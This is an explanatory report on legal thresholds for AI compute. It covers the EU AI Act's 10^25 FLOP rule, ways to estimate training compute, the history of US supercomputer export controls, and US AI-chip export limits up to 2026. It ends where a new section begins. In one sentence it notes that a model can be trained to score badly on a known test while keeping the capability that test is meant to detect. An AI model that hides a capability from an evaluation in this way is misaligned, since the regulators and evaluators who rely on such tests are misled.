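# How far rules on AI compute can be fixed before AI capabilities are known

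## What a rule on AI compute has to specify

Compute, short for computing power, means both the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the amount of calculation those chips carry out. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission and test the model for serious risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, recounts that President Trump revoked that order on entering office. Other rules restrict the sale of AI chips to rival countries or apply to the data centres that house the chips.

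Lawmakers worry about what an AI model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or build a weapon. These capabilities are hard to know before the model exists, and a law can take years to draft, pass and bring into force. So legislators base the rule on compute, which they can measure today, and rely on it to keep indicating capability. How long the rule holds depends on more than the number they choose, because it involves several separate decisions, some of which last much longer than others.

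### Chips, clusters and training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Most current models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers (parameters) that a computer adjusts little by little. A language model in training predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text, and the training program measures the error and corrects the parameters. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The work is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and AI chips can do many of these operations at once. Developers link thousands of such chips into a cluster, and a training run is one long job on that cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

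A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s, and relates to training compute as a car's speed relates to the distance it has covered. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

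Laws use both quantities. The 2023 US order set reporting duties for models by total operations and for computing clusters by operations per second. The difference matters because a cluster's speed shows what its owner could train, but the owner may be using the machines only to serve a finished model to customers. The operations used to serve a model are called inference compute. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but the total over all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

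Training starts with pre-training, a large run on general data, and continues with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason better. People disagree about how much of the compute used in post-training should count toward the total.

### Two estimates for one model

Developers and outsiders estimate training compute by one of two routes, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out in a guide to the subject. The first starts from the design of the model. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out the corrections means going back through the network, at about twice the cost of going forward, which triples the total. Hence the rule of thumb:

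training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta gives.

The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta's model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for training the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43%. Multiplying the training time, peak speed and utilisation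 gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10 to 25% above the design-based figure.

Much of the gap arises because the factor of six leaves out the operations that compare the tokens of a passage with one another. NVIDIA's count for this model, 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, is about 9% higher than the rule of thumb gives and would bring the whole run to about 4.1 × 10^25. Part of the rest is probably lost work. Meta lists more than 400 interruptions, most of them from faulty hardware. After a crash, a run resumes from its last saved state, but the chip-hours still include the time between that save and the crash.

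For this model, that is easily accurate enough for a law. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in an annex to its guidelines for model providers. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the permitted margin of error as 30%. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation could use the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, considers typical of large runs. This would give an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold and below the US one. But someone who forgot to account for utilisation would get 1.1 × 10^26 and wrongly place Llama above the US threshold. When a run is close to a threshold, the estimation method can decide whether the law applies.

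### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants a model's files protected from theft during training needs a trigger that works before training ends, so a test of the finished model comes too late. The amount of compute is known early because developers budget it first. Meta, for example, started with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and ran small experiments, none above 10^22 FLOP, to find the best model size for that budget. The experiments gave 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion.

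Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas AI chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power, sit in large buildings and come from a handful of suppliers. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so a regulator could compare those bills with a developer's declaration without seeing the model's design or data, though it would have to assume how much of the chips' capacity was used.

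Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per H100 hour, which they call rather optimistic. Their figures look low, since at the same price Llama's chip-hours come to about $56 million, or nearly $15 million for every 10^25 operations. Neither estimate includes staff or failed experiments, and the price of a given amount of compute falls over time.

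The link between compute and capability is the most important reason for basing rules on compute, but also the weakest. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

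The evidence is mixed on whether a model's capabilities can be predicted from its training compute. Meta used small experiments and some older models to forecast its large model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of reasoning, across four orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast was only slightly too low. That is impressive, but it is one company predicting one test with its own methods and data. OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero in arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, where performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, but regulators can take little comfort from this, since a user who needs a correct answer can't use a partly correct one either.

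Small models can also be dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A threshold set for large general models would not cover such a tool.

The alternatives also have problems. Developers can change the number of parameters without much changing what a model can do, and they can train a model to do badly on a known test while it keeps the ability that the test is meant to detect. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and leaving most decisions about safeguards to later evaluation. The European Commission similarly calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead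 of 2 August deadline*), but considers it the most appropriate one at present.

### Six choices in every rule

Heim and Koessler break the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks, which models, which metric, which threshold and which requirements. To judge how long a rule will last, we also need to know when it applies and who can change it. Combining risks and models into one choice, the trigger, leaves six choices in total. The AI Act's rule for the largest models illustrates all six.

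| Choice | What it settles | Answer in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact that brings a developer, model, chip or data centre under the rule | Training a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, past the threshold |
| Metric | The quantity to count | Cumulative training compute in floating-point operations |
| Number | The level at which the duty begins | 10^25 |
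| Duty | What follows | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| Date | When the duty starts to apply | 2 August 2025 |
| Power to revise | Who may change the rule without a new law | The Commission, by delegated act (a measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law) |

Each of these can go out of date at a different rate. The number is the most likely to do so, but the metric can become unsuitable even if the number doesn't need to change. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, whereas the US order counted "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler prefer the broader wording because developers may not always train with floating-point arithmetic. A plain count also treats every operation alike. The H100 runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the same chip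 can produce very different totals in an hour depending on the format.

A trigger weakens when the activity it is based on becomes less important. Developers can partly make up for using less compute in training by using more each time someone runs the model, and a rule that covers only training would miss that change. Duties can be more durable. A duty to report serious incidents makes sense whatever the size of the model, though a duty to run one particular test would be useful only while the test stayed informative.

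A less obvious problem is that a threshold can age before it applies. The EU legislature adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the threshold was already more than a year old when it first applied.

The power to revise a rule can disappear. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but that instruction ended with the order. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have given the same task to a new state body, but the governor vetoed the bill. Even if the power survives, it may go unused. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

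### Specified and technology-neutral rules

A specified rule names a technology, a metric or a number, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A technology-neutral rule states a result, a harm or a duty without naming a technology or how to measure it. An example is the ordinary duty in tort law to take reasonable care not to injure others, which applies to both the developer of an AI model and the maker of a ladder and contains no figure that could become outdated. This duty leaves the developer uncertain, because they may learn what reasonable care required only from a court, after the harm. Compute may still matter in court, since a judge could treat a very large training run as a sign that the harm was foreseeable.

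A specified rule lets developers know beforehand where the line is. If that line is a fixed compute threshold, it becomes outdated in two ways. The largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold that was above every existing model ends up below many of them, and duties meant for a few leading companies spread to ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do when legislators set it. The first change is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so a regulator with the power to revise it must still decide whether it is worse to cover ordinary companies or to miss models with the capabilities the threshold once captured.

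Heim and Koessler also consider a frontier-relative threshold, set for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It rises as the largest runs grow, without an official having to adjust it. But it does not address the problem that a given capability takes less compute to reach over time, and may make that problem worse, because the threshold keeps rising while the models below it improve.

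## Supercomputer export controls, 1990s to 2006

Long before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above a set speed. Civilian researchers used these machines for work such as weather forecasting, but governments could also use them to simulate nuclear explosions and break codes. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the early controls as fairly simple, because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms made almost all of them.

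In 1991, the Commerce Department began measuring computer speed by composite theoretical performance (CTP), according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress. CTP, a measure of speed like FLOP/s, is the number of operations a computer could perform each second if it never had to wait for data, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated it from the processor's design, without having to run a program.

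### Seven increases in eight years

The Commerce Department set the supercomputer threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992. In February 1994 its licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), raised it to 1,500. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost no fast computers to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. The disputes were about Tier 3, which covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The Tier 3 threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The civilian threshold matched the advice of a Stanford study, which, GAO reported in 1998, had concluded that attempts to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective.

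| Date of change | Licence threshold, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Licence threshold, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 (Tier 3 from here on) | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

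Military buyers had a lower limit than civilian buyers until August 2000. The government then raised the military limit from 12,500 to 28,000 and stopped distinguishing between the two groups, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a Commerce policy report. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the last two levels and link the jump to 190,000 with Intel's new Itanium processor.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions to the control threshold since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise. The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in March 2002, when the last increase took effect, doubling about every 12 months. Measured from the 1996 civilian threshold, the doubling time was about 15 months.

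Ordinary processors improved more slowly. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the same licensing office, now renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, rates Intel's 386 processor at about 6 MTOPS. Intel introduced the 386 in 1985, and the fastest ordinary desktop computers of 2004 reached about 12,000 MTOPS. Performance therefore doubled every 21 months, or every 16 if the rating is for the faster 386 that Intel sold from 1989.

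The threshold rose faster than chip speeds because officials also allowed for more chips in each machine. They set the 28,000 level just above the performance of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell in early 2001, and the 190,000 level to match a server with 32 Itanium processors. Between the two decisions, the number of processors quadrupled, while the speed of each slightly less than doubled.

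Raising the main limit left other figures in the regulations unchanged. One clause still referred to 500 MTOPS because officials had repeatedly overlooked it. When the formula changed in 2006, an anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, the level of a 386 processor.

### Writing 2,000 MTOPS into law

Many in Congress thought the limits of 1996 were too loose. Federal investigators were investigating alleged sales by IBM and Silicon Graphics to nuclear weapons sites in Russia and China. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control asked Congress to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to Tier 3. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes the compromise that President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997, as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above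 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious. It was not yet obvious in September 1998, when GAO's testimony *Export Controls* found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. But by August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor alone reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

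Reinsch also expected the long wait to make the government act early, but it didn't. Clinton sent the first report in July 1999, and the notice level rose to 6,500 on 23 January 2000 (Federal Register 1999). By then the original figure had been in force for 26 months. The executive branch took 20 months to propose a change, and the waiting period added only six.

The six-month wait mattered more once the levels began to change faster. In August 2000 the government raised the licence level to 28,000 immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, 2000). By then Clinton had announced the next licence level, 85,000. Officials based each increase on what manufacturers expected to sell within six months, so the forecast period had ended by the time the new notice level took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days for reports submitted from 30 October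 2000, according to the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*.

A related section of the act was more rigid. It required Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to a Tier 3 country, and it gave no one the authority to raise that threshold. Congress had to amend the section in October 1999 so that the threshold would follow the notice level. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2002 a Commerce official testified to a backlog of about 700 inspections in China, some for computers by then too slow to fall under the controls.

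### GAO's criticism and the executive's reply

The law required each presidential report to cover whether other countries could supply the faster machines, all the military uses buyers could make of them, and how those uses would affect national security. The reports gave little information on the last two. The Defense and Commerce departments had sponsored a study that listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the president's August 2000 report included only 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect US security.

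The evidence on supply could be weak too. The report used to justify the 2002 increase listed ten companies that would be producing 32-processor Itanium servers early that year. GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and had begun the review after a letter from a coalition of computer companies.

Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS threshold was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, rather than on the military uses of the machines. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. An Energy Department study had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers, and the sale of faster chips did not make that level any less useful to them. The threshold had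 come to reflect what companies could sell, and it gave little indication of what a buyer could do with the machine.

Some experts suggested tying the threshold automatically to mass-market sales or to a place on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, an early version of the frontier-relative threshold that Heim and Koessler discuss for AI. A government official objected that an index based on sales would not account for national security, but the same was true of officials' existing practice of adjusting the threshold to the market by hand.

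The State Department accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps but denied that they changed the conclusion. It argued that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively, because buyers could link uncontrolled computers together and run the vast majority of weapons work on them, though slightly more slowly. Commerce made the same point by quoting GAO's 2000 report, which had called the controls ineffective for this reason.

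GAO replied that linked computers were slower and harder to operate, and that a higher threshold spared buyers those problems. Two Defense Department offices thought that linking had made the controls ineffective, but the department's intelligence and technology security agencies thought that countries such as China still faced significant obstacles. State was probably right on the technical question, given how quickly ordinary hardware was improving. But even if the controls were failing, Congress was entitled to know what military advantage the United States was giving up, and the reports didn't include that information.

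### What a higher number could not fix

Officials can repair an outdated number by raising it. MTOPS had faults that would have remained at any level.

The best-known weakness of the MTOPS limit was that it did not account for clusters of ordinary computers. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. A GAO report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Each computer in a cluster could be far below the limit, so its exporter needed no licence, and the buyer could connect the computers after delivery.

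Clusters were less capable than supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems also can't be divided into parts that many computers solve at once. The 70,000 figure needs some caution too, because adding up the computers' ratings leaves out the time they spend sharing out tasks and exchanging results.

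A better formula for rating single machines would not have solved the problem of clusters. Commerce's advisers studied three alternatives to MTOPS, including a plain count of processors, and GAO concluded that none would solve it. The controls applied to the export of a single fast computer, and buyers could get the same computing power by linking slower ones.

The formula also ranked single machines badly. It depended heavily on clock rate (the number of steps a processor takes per second) and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS usable for single processors, but recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

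New designs then made the errors worse. Cheap processors gained instructions for handling sound and images, which work on numbers stored in few bits. CTP counted these operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said it therefore overstated the machines' capability for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably also understated the capability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were, in the bureau's view, more important for national security.

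Suppose an office server rates 30,000 MTOPS and a vector machine rates 20,000, but the vector machine is more useful for designing weapons. No MTOPS threshold could restrict the vector machine without also restricting the server, because the server has the higher rating.

The 1998 act made the metric hard to replace because it named MTOPS and let the president change only the threshold. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but kept them because the law required it. That December the United States told its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, that it could not support a European Union proposal to drop MTOPS, partly because of the same law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

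### Adjusted peak performance

The Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long, and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

APP = 0.9 × peak speed of vector processors + 0.3 × peak speed of other processors

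Commerce set the new threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a teraflop being a trillion FLOP/s. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s, and a computer with ordinary processors, whose speed was multiplied by 0.3, reached it at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 0.3 a rough approximation, based on how the two types compared over a range of applications.

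Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) corrected the ranking of the machines that worried officials in 2006. It counted only 64-bit arithmetic, which suited scientific simulation but would miss the 16-bit operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The United States now limits AI chips by a different measure. APP also did not bring clusters back under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It reserved the controls for specialised machines that buyers could not easily assemble themselves.

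The switch from MTOPS to APP also showed that some obstacles were less firm than officials had claimed. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that a similar measure, adjusted gigaflops, would share the faults of MTOPS and be unacceptable to the Wassenaar partners. Commerce had said that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. But the partners accepted APP, and the administration sent Congress the usual report in February 2006 while the act still referred to MTOPS.

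GAO (2006) found that this report, too, did not fully address what the 1998 act required. The new APP threshold also went out of date. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to raise it, according to a US rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and the president sent Congress another report in February 2011.

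## US export limits on AI chips since 2022

Adjusted peak performance (APP) stayed in the export regulations, but officials could not use it to restrict chips that do AI calculations in 16 or 8 bits. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a separate control on individual chips bound for China, and it has rewritten the limits several times since. Nvidia twice released chips for the Chinese market that fell just outside the latest limits, and the government then changed what it measured.

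### October 2022: speed and connections

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. The control covered any chip that reached both of these limits:

speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

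data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

Multiplying operations per second by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

The limit on connections made sense for training, because the chips in a cluster have to exchange results at every step.

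Both numbers closely match Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. Its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB/s. The newer H100 reaches 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its links carry 900 GB/s. Exporters needed a licence to send either chip to China, and the bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

Since a chip had to reach both limits, a manufacturer could avoid the control by lowering just one figure. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, left the speed of AI calculations unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The control also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, but Nvidia said in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. The H800 performed AI calculations at more than three times the speed set in the rule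 and needed no licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### October 2023: total processing performance

A year later the bureau had concluded that chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the limit on connections and kept the figure of 4,800, which became a limit on total processing performance (TPP):

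TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

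The new definition mostly clarified the old one. Exporters had complained that the 2022 text never defined an "operation" and that its mention of bit manipulation could cover any data processing. The multiply-accumulate step in the new definition is much harder to misread, and an exporter can usually calculate a chip's performance under it by multiplying the speed on the datasheet by the bit length.

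Under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer who couldn't get one fast chip could order several smaller ones and connect them, as buyers of ordinary computers had done under the MTOPS controls. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same. To lower the density, a manufacturer has to get less calculation out of the same silicon, which makes computing power more expensive for the buyer. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so adding cheap older silicon doesn't lower the density.

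For data-centre chips, the two measures combined as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau before export |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau before export |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* uses the term "grey zone" for chips that could be exported with only notice to the US government. The notice requirement let officials examine chips that were within the limits but might defeat their purpose. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip links no longer exempted them.

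Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also avoided the grey zone. Its reported speed was 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, only 32 below the level at which the bureau required notice for chips with a density of at least 1.6. Its silicon was the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the other notice limit of 3.2. Nvidia probably designed the chip to stay below both limits.

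Nvidia announced the H200 in the same month. It has the same calculating speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but faster memory. The next table shows the results of the 2022 and 2023 tests for all six chips, using published specifications for the fastest data-centre version of each.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
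|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but its memory is faster, and it has the full 900 GB/s links that the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China.

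### Memory bandwidth and the H20

TPP measures how fast a chip can multiply numbers but not how fast it can fetch them from memory. MTOPS had the same fault. The 2022 rule measured data transfer but expressly excluded transfers between a chip and its working memory.

This omission matters little for training, where a chip can read a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens at once, so calculation is usually the slower part. Inference is different because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters again for each new token.

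A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, a chip reads all 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations. An H20 can read that much data 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20's arithmetic units could handle more than 2,000 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time. The H20 is therefore roughly a fifth faster than the H100 on this task, although its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a sixth as high.

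However, companies usually group requests so that a single pass through the parameters produces a token for every user. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 reaches its limit at nearly 300. This calculation leaves out the memory that each user's earlier tokens take up. The H100 is also much better at processing long prompts, whose tokens a chip can handle together. So the H20 was a strong inference chip for its TPP, but not better than the H100 in general. The H20's memory also helps with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model generates large numbers of trial answers.

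The Bureau of Industry and Security already knew that memory was important. The control list reproduced in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restricts exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. But the control excludes memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, if processing is the product's main function. A Chinese company could therefore buy the memory stacks as part of an H20, despite the restriction on selling them separately.

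In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company had built up stock for China that it could no longer sell there. It first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026) and then booked about $4.5 billion.

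Officials imposed the requirement by letter to the company, so they could act without drafting a new limit for the control list. Rivals that wanted to sell in China had to treat the H20 as the limit, comparing their chips with it and guessing how the government would weigh memory against links. The restriction didn't keep the H20 out of China for long. The government cleared it about half a year before the H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which puts the H20's clearance around the middle of 2025.

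### January 2026: a ceiling above the H200

According to JD Supra (2026), President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 and AMD sell the MI325X in China in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed its policy five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

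The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, well within both ceilings. AMD's specifications for the MI325X give a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the ceiling, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. Officials evidently chose which products to allow and then set the ceilings to fit them, much as they had with MTOPS and Intel's processors.

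The rule is much harder to design around than the earlier ones. In 2022 a chip escaped control if it stayed below either of two limits. Under the 2026 policy it has to stay below both, and the exporter has to meet further conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports to China and Macau don't exceed half of the TPP that the company has shipped to US customers in the same product.
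- Exports don't delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The cap of one half would rule out another H20 even without the condition on existing products, because a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no US sales, so its quota would be zero. The bureau also defined memory bandwidth to include every connection between the processor and its memory chips, wherever they are, unless the exporter has already counted that connection as interconnect. The policy sets no separate ceiling on interconnect and only requires exporters to report it. A future design might therefore move some memory traffic into that category, and officials would have to notice this in the case-by-case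 review.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Officials seem to have accepted much of that argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded in internal discussions that H200 sales could slow China's efforts to replace American chips, provided that China could not get newer designs.

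The two new ceilings also reversed earlier policy. When the Biden administration introduced the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale" under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He wanted to keep as large a lead as possible, and a fixed limit suited that aim because the gap between 4,800 and the best American chips would widen each year without any new decision. The H200 policy brought back something close to the sliding scale, but with fixed ceilings. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip in December 2025 and two behind by November 2026, with the ceilings still unchanged.

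### The AI Diffusion rule and other long-range numbers

US regulators wrote the rules on single chips mostly in response to products already on the market. With the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, they tried to plan the worldwide distribution of AI computing power for three years.

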